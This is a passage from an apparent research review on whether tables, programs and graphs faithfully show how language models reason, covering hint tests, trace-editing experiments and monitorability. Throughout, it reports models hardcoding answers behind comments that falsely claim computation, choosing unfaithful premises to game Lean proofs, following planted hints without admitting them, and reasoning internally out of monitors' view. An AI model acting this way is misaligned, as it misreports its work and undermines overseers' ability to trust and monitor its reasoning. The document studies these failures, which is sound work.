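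Lyu and colleagues give the example "Would an apple sink in water?" The model writes that an apple's density is about 0.75 grams per cubic centimeter and water's is 1, and Datalog compares the two numbers and returns no. The program doesn't show where the 0.75 came from. A model that already associated apples with floating could have picked any number below 1. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the translation stage "still opaque".

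Their traces also contain English subquestions as comments next to the code, partly to help users who can't program. The interpreter skips the comments, and in the main experiments nothing forced them to match the code. Someone who reads only the English therefore sees only the part of the trace that the guarantee doesn't cover. Removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets tested.

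A faithful program can also reach a right answer from false premises. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, people judged only 66.7 per cent of the programs that produced right answers to be completely correct, though some of their objections were mistaken. One question was whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The model correctly answered yes, but its trace included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

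*Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic puzzles for a solver, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is about correctness rather than faithfulness, since a faithful program can still be wrong.

### Programs written around an answer

Current models often reason at length before they write a program, so they may find the answer first. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes a way to check for this. A grader reads the earlier prose, notes any complete answer in it, and compares that answer with the program's output. The grader then labels the program "hardcoded" if it prints an answer without computing it, or "partly fixed" if it does some computation but the model made some of the decisions in prose and wrote them into the code.

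A hard-coded answer is easy to find when it is a bare number, but some are better hidden. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) reports 1,843 bare constants in place of solutions, and 792 functions that did arithmetic on the problem number and returned a plausible result without using the problem itself. These functions do compute their outputs, so an audit that looked only for constants would miss them. In 18 cases, a comment falsely described a value as computed by the program.

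Models can also choose premises to suit a conclusion. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examines this in Lean, where a proof can be valid even though its premises misstate the original problem. Models that translated the problem and proved the result in a single step rarely chose premises this way, even under conditions meant to encourage it. Splitting the work into two stages did not prevent unfaithful translations. GPT-5 invented extra premises during the proof stage, which comparing the two stages could reveal. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language model acting as judge did not detect the errors.

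Leaving out unstated premises can also lower accuracy. In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models were more accurate than a solver partly because they used unstated background assumptions. The solver often returned "neutral" where the models answered that a conclusion followed, because the formal version lacked a linking assumption. Lyu and colleagues' math results fit the "strong synergy" they reported between faithfulness and accuracy, but on StrategyQA their method scored 63.0 per cent, compared with 72.5 for a chain of thought, and many of its errors there came from faulty Datalog.

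### A tool that applies the rule

Somov and colleagues tried a partial form of execution in their study of edited structures. The model still wrote a checklist, query or trace, but then had to pass it to a tool. For a chemistry rubric, the call would look like `calculate_score([True, False, True, ...])`, and the tool would apply the fixed rule and return the grade. To test an edit, the researchers showed the model the altered structure and checked whether it passed the altered values to the tool.

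The experiment compared eight models with and without the tool. With it, the gap between self-consistency and the strong score, which also requires the answer to match after the edit, fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were small models on chemistry, where the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and stayed at 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B.

On fact-checking, the paper's text and its main results disagree about the starting gaps, but no gap was above 0.03 with the tool.

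A small gap is also less informative than it sounds. A model that never makes a usable call has a self-consistency of zero, a strong score of zero and therefore no gap. Somov and colleagues report the gaps for this experiment without the two scores behind them, but accuracy suggests that failed calls were common on some tasks. These are averages over all twelve models in the study:

| Task | What the model passes to the tool | Accuracy when the model answers | Accuracy when the tool answers |
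|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubrics | A list of true and false values | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | A list of true and false values | 59% | 50% |
| Table queries | The query, word for word | 49% | 28% |
| Code traces | The whole trace | 40% | 30% |

The answer to a table query is either true or false, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. An accuracy of 28 per cent must mean that many queries did not run.

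### Difficulty or bypass

The smaller gaps have two possible explanations. The models may have tried to follow the edited structure but misapplied the rule, which the tool applies perfectly. Or they may have ignored the structure and answered from the question, which the tool call prevents. Somov and colleagues favor the first explanation overall and the second for code traces.

Results with the tool can't separate these explanations, because the tool removes both problems at once. It does the calculation and leaves the model no place to write its own answer. The results for each task without the tool are better evidence.

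The table query results support difficulty as the explanation. A nested query over a whole table is hard to work out internally, and the models agreed with the researchers' replacement queries more often than with their own. The chemistry results also mostly support difficulty, since the larger models miscounted about as often before an edit as after it. The small models' remaining gaps suggest that some of them had trouble even copying eight values into a list.

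The results for code traces suggest that models bypass the trace when they answer, rather than trying to run it and failing. The most capable models were among the worst at following an edited trace, which would be strange if they were just unable to run the code. Accuracy also fell by ten points on average when software computed the result from the trace, so the models had probably been giving some right answers that their traces didn't support. Broken tool calls could account for part of that fall.

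The evidence from fact-checking is mixed. Agreement between the model's answer and the structure falls sharply after an edit to the structure, which suggests that several models bypass it when they answer. But some of the improvement from having a tool compute the answer may come from the tool knowing a rule that the model had to guess.

A cleaner test would be to give the model only the edited structure and the rule, without the question or the evidence, and ask it to apply the rule. Any remaining failures would be due to the difficulty of applying the rule. If the model's answers matched the edited structure much more often, the deleted text must have been interfering with the model's use of the structure.

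### What is left to test when the model only copies

With the tool, the model only has to copy a structure that appears a few lines earlier, so success is very little evidence of how it reasons. A model that decided a claim was false and then filled in the checklist to match would still get a perfect strong score, because it would pass the right values to the tool before an edit and the altered values after it.

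Developers could also leave out the copying. The researchers' software already extracts the checklist by simple pattern matching, so it could send the values straight to the scoring rule. Every edit would then take effect, and the gap would be zero for any model, even one that filled in its checklists at random.

Computing the answer from the structure would still be useful. A doctor who corrected an item on a diagnostic checklist could rely on the correction to change the result, whereas models followed corrections less reliably than any other kind of edit. The doctor would control the final decision but would know no more than before about why the model ticked the original boxes.

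### Training models to write graphs that software runs

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained small models to write their reasoning as a graph for software to run. The team overlaps with the one behind the editing experiments. In their format, the pens problem would look like this:

```
[{"id": "boxes", "type": "const", "value": 3},
 {"id": "pens_per_box", "type": "const", "value": 12},
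 {"id": "returned", "type": "const", "value": 5},
 {"id": "delivered", "type": "op", "op": "mul",
  "inputs": ["boxes", "pens_per_box"]},
 {"id": "left", "type": "op", "op": "sub",
  "inputs": ["delivered", "returned"]}]
```

In the model's graph, a "const" node holds a number, and an "op" node names an operation and its inputs. Operation nodes have no place for a result, so the model never writes the result itself. Software runs the nodes in order and takes the value of the last one as the answer. For proof tasks, the graph instead records which facts support each conclusion.

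GPT-4o wrote the reference graphs for the arithmetic tasks, and the researchers ran each one to check its result. They also required the last node to be an operation, so that a graph couldn't simply state the answer as a constant. (A graph that added zero to the answer would still get past this rule.)

The models first learned to imitate these graphs. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes 16 graphs for a problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. On arithmetic tasks, the score had three parts:

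- 2 points for a valid graph, or −2 for an invalid one
- 3 points if the graph gives the right result, 1 or 0.5 if it comes close, and a penalty otherwise
- 1 point for each value in the graph that also appears in the reference graph.

The pens graph would score 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, since its five values (3, 12, 5, 36 and 31) all match. If the model added the returned pens instead of subtracting them, the graph would give 41. It would then score 2 − 0.5 + 4 = 5.5, since it would lose half a point for the wrong result and four values would still match.

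The researchers included the points for matching values because a model might otherwise reach right answers by shortcuts. But when they removed these points for one model, its accuracy barely changed (44.0 per cent without them and 43.9 with them). They did not test whether the points made the graphs more faithful.

### Results on five datasets

The four models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Falcon 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, which have 2 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives their average scores. GSM8K+ is a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators, and iGSM consists of computer-generated puzzles with many irrelevant details.

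| Dataset | Prose, imitation | Prose, reinforcement learning | Graph, imitation | Graph, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| iGSM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Graphs did best on four of the five datasets and were much shorter on some tasks. On iGSM, Qwen3 4B averaged 233 tokens with graphs and 1,423 after reinforcement learning in prose.

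The comparison favors graphs in some ways. For the two proof datasets, a response had to reproduce the reference proof exactly, and reinforcement learning for models that wrote prose rewarded only the final answer and the format. On GSM8K+, software applied the unfamiliar operators to the graphs, while the models that wrote prose had to apply them themselves. The iGSM result is more convincing because it depends only on getting the right number.

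Executing the graphs did not reveal most of the remaining mistakes. On GSM8K+, 72 to 87 per cent of failures involved a wrong operation or formula, usually in a graph that ran successfully.

### Why graphs did badly on competition math

After reinforcement learning, models scored 0.19 on MATH with graphs and 0.61 with prose. Models that had learned to answer with no working scored 0.26, better than those using graphs.

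Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of these problems in training and could recall solutions in prose but not as graphs. They tested how well a model predicts a sample, first alone and then after another sample from the same dataset. The extra sample normally improves prediction but tends to disrupt recall of memorized text. The test flagged 45.9 per cent of MATH samples for Qwen3 4B, compared with 14.9 per cent for an older model whose training data predates the dataset.

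Memory probably helped the prose models, but it doesn't explain the pattern across models very well. Falcon 3 had the most flagged samples (70.8 per cent) and lost 44 points by using graphs instead of prose, while Qwen3 lost 55 points with far fewer flagged samples. Gemma 2 had the fewest flagged samples and the smallest loss, which fits the explanation. With only four models, this is weak evidence either way.

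The format itself may be a larger part of the problem. A solver can often read the operations for a school math problem straight from the text, but most of the work in a competition problem is finding the right formula. The graph has no room for trying out ideas, so the model has to commit to its first node before it has explored the problem. A test on newly written competition problems would show how much of the loss remains when no model can have seen the solutions.

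### Did the models use their graphs?

In the accuracy experiments, the models wrote only graphs. To test faithfulness, the researchers had them add a written answer after the graph. Training included two extra rewards, 3 points if the written answer was correct and 3 points if it matched the graph's result, right or wrong. The researchers then applied the editing test from Somov and colleagues. The table gives the average strong scores.

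| Dataset | Two examples, no training | Graph, imitation | Graph, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 2.1% | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| MATH | 1.7% | 21.4% | 40.2% |
| ProofWriter | 28.8% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| GSM8K+ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training clearly helped on three datasets. The paper also contrasts its graphs with chains of thought that rationalize an answer after the fact, but it has no measurement to support that contrast. Neither the main faithfulness comparison nor the full results in the appendix include a model trained on prose. The untrained models are a poor substitute because they were bad at writing graphs. On iGSM, the untrained Qwen3 4B's graphs gave the right result 5 per cent of the time, while its written answers were right 57 per cent of the time.

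Senatorov and colleagues also compare the accuracy of the executed graphs with that of the written answers, and treat a small difference as necessary for faithfulness. On MATH, Qwen3 4B scored 29.4 per cent with its graphs and 29.8 per cent with its written answers. Despite these similar scores, the two gave the same value only 69 per cent of the time, and they were often wrong in different ways.

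The iGSM scores for Llama 3.2 3B either cover different sets of problems or include an error. The written answer matched the graph in 97.7 per cent of cases before an edit and 65.7 per cent after it. If both figures covered the same problems, at least 63.4 per cent would have matched both times, but the reported strong score is 50.3 per cent.

### When plus no longer means plus

The zeros for GSM8K+ are the most revealing result. GSM8K+ keeps each GSM8K problem and its graph but gives the four arithmetic symbols new meanings, which are stated in the prompt and change from one problem to the next. In one example, *a* + *b* means *a* + *b* − 2.

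Suppose the pens problem came with these invented definitions:

*a* × *b* means *a* + 2*b* + 1  *a* − *b* means 2*a* − *b*

The number delivered is now 3 + 24 + 1 = 28, and the number left is 56 − 5 = 51. The graph is unchanged, with one "mul" node and one "sub" node, because only the software that runs it needs the new definitions. A model that wrote this graph followed by "ANSWER: 31" would have a correct graph but a wrong answer.

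Qwen3 4B did this on a large scale:

| Qwen3 4B on GSM8K+ | Executed graph right | Written answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples, no training | 10.79% | 21.22% |
| Graph, imitation | 43.20% | 0.51% |
| Graph, reinforcement learning | 44.29% | 0.20% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's written answer was right in about three of 1,409 problems, but 42.0 per cent of its written answers matched the solutions to the original GSM8K problems. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model wrote a good graph but took its answer from memory, independently of the graph.

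That is possible, but the model could have reached the same answers in two other ways. It might have calculated 31 from the question with ordinary arithmetic, or it might have followed its own graph but given "mul" and "sub" their ordinary meanings, ignoring only the new definitions. The second explanation fits the similarity between 44.29 and 42.0 per cent as well as memory does, because a correct graph gives the original solution when the operators have their usual meanings.

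The iGSM results show that the model could plausibly have done this. Those problems showed no sign of being in its training data, and its written answers matched its graphs 90 per cent of the time. For this model, the memory test flagged only 28.2 per cent of the original GSM8K samples, which is lower than the percentage of answers it reproduced. However, the test is only a rough guide to what a model can recall.

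The researchers could separate these explanations by running each graph with ordinary operators and comparing the result with the written answer. The comparison is informative when the graph is wrong. In those cases, an answer that matches the graph's ordinary result probably came from the graph, while for one that matches the original solution, the model must have bypassed the graph. Repeating the check after an edit would show whether the answer changed with the graph. The paper doesn't report either check, and its strong score of zero can't show whether the model ignored the graph or applied the wrong arithmetic to it.

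The format may also have made the new operators too hard to use. The untrained model wrote correct answers 21 per cent of the time, and after training on prose solutions it solved 37 per cent of the problems. A prose solution includes the intermediate results, so the model can apply one new operator at a time. A graph leaves these results out, so the model has to work through the whole chain internally before it writes the answer. Reinforcement learning could do little to fix this, because a model that almost never writes the correct answer is almost never rewarded for it.

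If software runs the graph, a user sees 51 and can trace it through every node, so the graph is a faithful record of how the system produced that number. The same model would have written 31 if asked to finish the problem itself, and the user could not have known that from the graph.

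## What can shape an answer without appearing in the displayed reasoning?

A model's answer can depend on a suggestion in the question, something it remembers from training, or calculations it never writes down. Reading a trace won't reveal these influences if the model leaves them out, and editing a trace only tests how the answer responds to what the trace contains. Researchers have therefore planted influences and checked whether the trace mentioned them. Nearly all of these experiments used prose traces, so applying their findings to tables and checklists takes some inference.

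### Planting a hint

Suppose the pens problem included the remark "A professor thinks the answer is 41." In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model the question once without the remark and once with it. If the model switches from 31 to 41, the remark almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers read the trace to see whether it mentions the remark's influence.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version the prompt suggested an answer, and in another the right answer to every worked example was option A. The models chose the suggested option or A more often, but gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

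*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful current version. The hint always points to a wrong answer, and the researchers use only questions that the model answers correctly without it, so they don't mistake the model's ordinary errors for the hint's effect. The questions are open-ended, which makes it unlikely that a model will land on the hinted answer by chance. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose traces admit the hint's influence) / (all switched answers)

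A low rate of mentioning planted hints is good evidence that traces leave out things that matter, but a high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness because the test covers only the hints someone thought to plant.

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so they have more room to mention a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

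These rates are low, but older models had lower ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports a test in which a black square marked the right answer in each worked example and a possibly wrong option in the final question. Among models without special training in reasoning, the best mentioned the square in 3 per cent of the cases where it switched its answer. Three reasoning models did so in 17, 25 and 35 per cent.

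### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Young ran the largest of these tests on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Five of the hints were pieces of text, and they changed the answer to the hinted one in about a third of runs. (A sixth, which moved the hinted option to first place, rarely worked.)

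Young scored the traces in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, software searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and passed only the unclear cases to three other language models.

| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
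| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The row for the professor is the most informative. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. In the rest, the model presumably noted the opinion and then gave a seemingly independent argument for the same answer. A reader of those traces would know about the hint but could easily conclude that it made no difference.

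Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with Claude as judge. Model size explained very little of this variation, and none of the models acknowledged every influence. The percentages depend heavily on the set-up, so it would be unwise to read them as fixed properties of the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its earlier rate, and Young's hints were blunter than those in the earlier test. The hint about the stolen answer key included an instruction to use the information.

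Commercial models can also follow a hint without mentioning it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the models followed hints towards wrong answers to medical questions 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of those cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests how a hint can shape an answer without being mentioned. The researchers took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned it, and pasted the opening sentences after the same question without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model went on to give the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Models given the hint also wrote "Wait", a word that often comes before a correction, 30 per cent less frequently.

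A hint can influence which facts a model recalls and whether it rechecks them, even when every sentence the model writes is true. Someone who checked the trace step by step would then find nothing wrong.

### No column for the hint

No one appears to have published a hint test on tables, checklists or other fixed forms. In the closest study, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models split a question into subquestions. The researchers used hints from Turpin and colleagues' experiments and never saw a model mention the hints.

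Splitting a question into subquestions did not by itself make models less susceptible to an answer suggested in the prompt. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when models answered without any reasoning, by more when they used a chain of thought, and by still more when they wrote subquestions and answers in one continuous text. Answering each subquestion in a separate prompt, without the suggestion, removed only some of the effect. Keeping the subquestions apart from the suggestion seems to have helped more than the question-and-answer layout did.

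We can roughly infer what would happen with a table from its format. If the professor's remark pushes a model towards 41, Jin and Lu's standard header gives the model no natural place to record that influence. The model could change the second row to 36 + 5 = 41, or leave both rows correct but still answer 41. A person who knows the problem could notice the changed row, and a program could catch an answer that doesn't match the rows. Either error would be visible, but nobody could tell from the table what had caused it.

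Cells that record a judgement are more worrying. Suppose a model is grading a chemistry response, and the file includes a note that the student is one of the best in the class. The note might lead the model to mark a doubtful rubric item true instead of false. Software can't recompute that item, the grade will still match the checklist, and the entry will look like any other. Prose would at least have given the model a chance to mention the note.

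Some forms go further and forbid the disclosure. A prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) requires strict JSON with an answer followed by an explanation of one to three sentences, and adds that the explanation "must be based only on information in the context". A model that had recalled the answer from training couldn't say so without breaking the rule. (The prompt openly calls the explanation post hoc, meaning that the model writes it after the answer.)

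Designers could instead add a required field, such as "anything outside the evidence that affected this answer". A model might then report an influence it would otherwise have omitted, but it might also write "none" by default or invent an influence.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) suggests that a field asking a model to explain its output would be unreliable. The researchers inserted a thought into a model's own reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein, justified by a strange or plausible-sounding reason. They later asked the model to explain its output. The inserted thoughts changed the outputs, but the models did not admit it.

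A proper test of a field that asks about outside influences would need questions with and without a planted hint. Researchers could then count how often models reported a real influence and how often they reported one that didn't exist. They would also have to check whether the field changed the answers, because asking a model about outside influences may make it rely on them less.

Requiring a structured format doesn't seem to make models more or less suggestible, though only one comparison is available. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models approved or denied requests that came with emotional stories. The stories shifted decisions by about half a percentage point in JSON and 0.8 points in free text, and neither shift was distinguishable from zero. Because the stories had so little effect, the experiment can't show whether JSON or free text is more likely to omit such an influence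 from the displayed reasoning.

### Measuring what goes around the trace

In Jia and colleagues' terms, a hint test checks for failures of completeness, in which the question affects the answer in a way that the trace doesn't show. Their three conditions are independent, so a trace can be necessary to the answer and still leave out part of what influenced it.

Jia and colleagues turned the conditions into measurements that don't require a planted hint. For completeness, they stop the model from looking back at the question *Q* while it produces the answer *A*, so that it has only the trace *T*, and compare its probabilities with the usual ones. For necessity, they hide the trace instead:

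direct effect of the question = KL(*P*(*A* | *Q*, *T*) ‖ *P*(*A* | *T*))

dependence on the trace = KL(*P*(*A* | *Q*, *T*) ‖ *P*(*A* | *Q*))

KL is again the distance between two probability distributions. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.9 when given the full context and 0.4 when given only the trace. If we count all the other options as one outcome, the direct effect is about 0.79 bits. The trace alone does not account for the model's confidence, so something in the question must be affecting the answer directly.

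The measurements were tested on two models, using cases where the model's answer had changed after a hint. A panel of four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3 per cent. The second formula ranked the two models in the wrong order. It suggested that Qwen3-8B depended less on its trace, even though Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint more often.

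That may be less odd than it looks, because the comparison used disclosure of a hint to test a measure of dependence on the trace, and a model can disclose a hint without depending on the trace. For example, a model that writes "the professor says C, so I will answer C" has disclosed the influence, but it would probably also have answered C with the trace hidden, because the professor's opinion is still in the question.

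Jia and colleagues prefer another method, which calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each token. They then add up the shares for the question and the trace. The method ranked the two models as expected, though a comparison of only two models is weak evidence for choosing a measure.

In a reasoning graph, the same problem can arise at every step. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first find the smallest set of earlier steps that would justify each step. They then measure how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on the rest of its earlier reasoning. For step *Aᵢ* with supporting steps σ, the hidden dependence is

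*I*(*Aᵢ* ; earlier steps outside σ | *Q*, σ)

The measure of hidden dependence is zero if the other steps add no information once the question and the supporting steps are known. It would detect cases like Cohen and Cohen's sabotaged sports step, which used a value missing from its declared inputs. Models' answers were less certain when hidden dependence was high, but hidden dependence had no consistent relationship with whether the answers were right. Because the measure takes the whole question as given at every step, a hint in the question could influence every step without raising the score.

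### Easy problems and hard ones

The answer depends on the trace more for some problems than for others. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the corrupted step, point out the mistake and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

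| Questions | Usual accuracy | Ignored the bad step | Corrected it openly | Ended with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH (logic and symbol puzzles) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the reliable one. Among the cases that ended correctly, the share sorted as ignoring the step rather than correcting it ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on the instructions given to the language model that did the sorting. But two people who independently read 500 continuations agreed every time on which ones had followed the error.

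The rows differ in type of error as well as difficulty, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the school math problems and inserted false statements elsewhere. They therefore also tested false statements in school math, which led to wrong answers only 6.5 per cent of the time, and altered numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic, which did so 64.5 per cent of the time. Among MMLU subjects, which all had the same format and kinds of false statement, the rate ranged from 7.5 per cent for high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent for global facts.

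Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of edit. The large effect of difficulty is well supported, but the small effect of the kind of edit is hard to reconcile with their own figures. On BBH's arithmetic tasks, false statements produced wrong answers at most 24 per cent of the time, and altered numbers more than doubled that rate.

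An earlier experiment also fits the link with difficulty, since GPT-4 evidently needed its written steps to multiply but not to add. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaced those steps with random ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 4.0 per cent on multiplication, but only from 99.8 to 99.4 per cent on addition.

This matters for structured formats because many of the experiments on them used GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems. School math is convenient because everyone agrees on the answers and the steps are easy to lay out, but it is also where a capable model relies least on written steps. A clear table of a school math solution is therefore poor evidence that tables show how models reason.

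Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone monitoring models. On easy problems the trace is uninformative, and on hard ones errors spread before the monitor can act. The second claim seems too pessimistic. If an answer depends on the trace, it is worth checking the trace before acting on the answer, and locating errors is most useful in those cases.

### Blocking the direct path

One way to keep a model from going straight from the question to the answer is to block its direct access to the question while it writes the answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens when it writes a new one. Attention gives each earlier token a weight. During the answer, *CASE* sets the weights of the question's tokens to zero, so the answer has to draw on the trace.

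The model first goes through training with four kinds of example:

- an ordinary question, chain of thought and answer
- the same question with different reasoning that leads to another answer, which the model has to give
- a question with a misleading hint, where the reasoning and answer stay as they were
- the reasoning and answer with the question removed.

For the last three, training grades only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to write the altered reasoning itself.

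The researchers combined four tests of faithfulness into a score between 0 and 1. On easy science questions, training and blocking together raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.165 to 0.646 and its accuracy from 92.2 to 94.4 per cent. Training alone raised the faithfulness score to only 0.217, while blocking alone raised it to 0.627, so blocking accounted for nearly all of the gain.

Some of that gain follows almost automatically from the design. When one test replaced the trace with a row of dots, Llama's answers changed 4 per cent of the time before *CASE* and 64 per cent after. But with the question blocked and the trace gone, the model had little to go on except the answer options and had to guess. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, where the statement to be judged had to stay visible, swapping the question while keeping the trace changed Llama's answer 48 per cent of the time, compared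 with 38 per cent before *CASE*.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that the block applies to the question's tokens but not to information the model has already taken from them. As the model writes each word of the trace, it forms internal states that can carry information from the question, including a hint or even a finished answer. The final answer can draw on those states even when the trace doesn't express that information.

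Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which they removed the question and had the model answer from the written trace alone. Accuracy was lower than with the block. The internal states had apparently held useful information that the written trace did not, and a person reading the trace would miss it.

Jia and colleagues apply similar blocks only during training updates, so the model can still access the question when in use. They target cases such as a model repairing faulty code by inserting a table of the expected test results while its trace describes an honest search for the bug. They report that their training made such shortcuts more visible in the trace.

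Both methods could be used with a table instead of prose. A hint would then have to affect the answer through the table's cells or the model's internal states behind them. If it did so through a wrong sum, an ordinary audit could find the error.

### A table written after the reasoning

Many systems separate reasoning from presentation. A model may reason in free prose and then fill in a table, and some commercial products show users a summary instead of the raw trace. In both cases the reader sees a second text about the reasoning, which can be unfaithful even when the original trace is faithful.

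In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6 per cent of their final replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the reply format could also explain it. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter has no room to mention the hint. In either case, a user who sees only a reply that omits the hint can't tell that it appeared in the reasoning.

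A table made in this way can be entirely correct about the problem. Imagine that a model gets 31 pens by working through the sum, by remembering the puzzle, or by accepting a professor's suggestion and finding that it checks out. Asked for a table afterwards, it would write the same two rows each time. Let *S* be the table and *R* the process that produced the answer. If the model builds the table from the question and answer alone, then

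*I*(*S* ; *R* | *Q*, *A*) = 0

so a reader who already knows the question and the answer learns nothing about the process from the table. A different model that had never seen the original reasoning could have written it just as well.

Instructions for reconstructing reasoning can make the result look richer than the original. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to outline tagged steps and then write a paragraph for each. For any nontrivial task, the outline must include at least one step of certain special kinds, such as a diagnostic check. A reader who found a check in the finished trace would naturally assume that the model had checked something at that point, but the step might be there only because the prompt required it.

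Tidying a trace also removes the flaws that reveal it as unfaithful. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought. They judged 23 per cent of the chains with right answers to be unfaithful, and 52 per cent of those with wrong answers. The most common sign was a skipped step, followed by a selective explanation. The experts could judge only from the text, so they will have missed unfaithful chains that read smoothly. A table with a row for every step would also have hidden many of the unfaithful chains they caught, because whoever filled it in would have supplied the missing steps.

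Editing such a table can give a misleading result. DeepSeek-R1 writes private thinking, then a set of visible steps, then the answer. Fu and colleagues replaced the thinking with random text but kept the visible steps, and accuracy barely changed on any task. When they kept the thinking and randomized the visible steps, accuracy on addition fell from 99.6 to 27.8 per cent. R1 seems to take its answer from the visible steps, even when it has already solved the problem in its thinking. A table in place of those steps would pass a test of whether the answer changes to match an edit, even though the reasoning happened elsewhere.

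The best protection is to keep the raw trace and link each table cell to the passage it came from, so that readers can check whether the table is a fair summary. They still can't see anything the raw trace omits.

### Reasoning that is never written down

Models can do much more reasoning internally than they could when Korbak and colleagues wrote about it in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

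The clearest example comes from a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was for problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large.

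Developers can't easily avoid giving models the ability to reason without written steps, because it comes with making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects similar evidence, asks all the leading laboratories to publish how text prediction and reasoning without written steps are related in their own models.

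OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. Filling in a schema takes a similar skill, so a model that has it will produce cleaner tables but will also be better able to leave information out of them.

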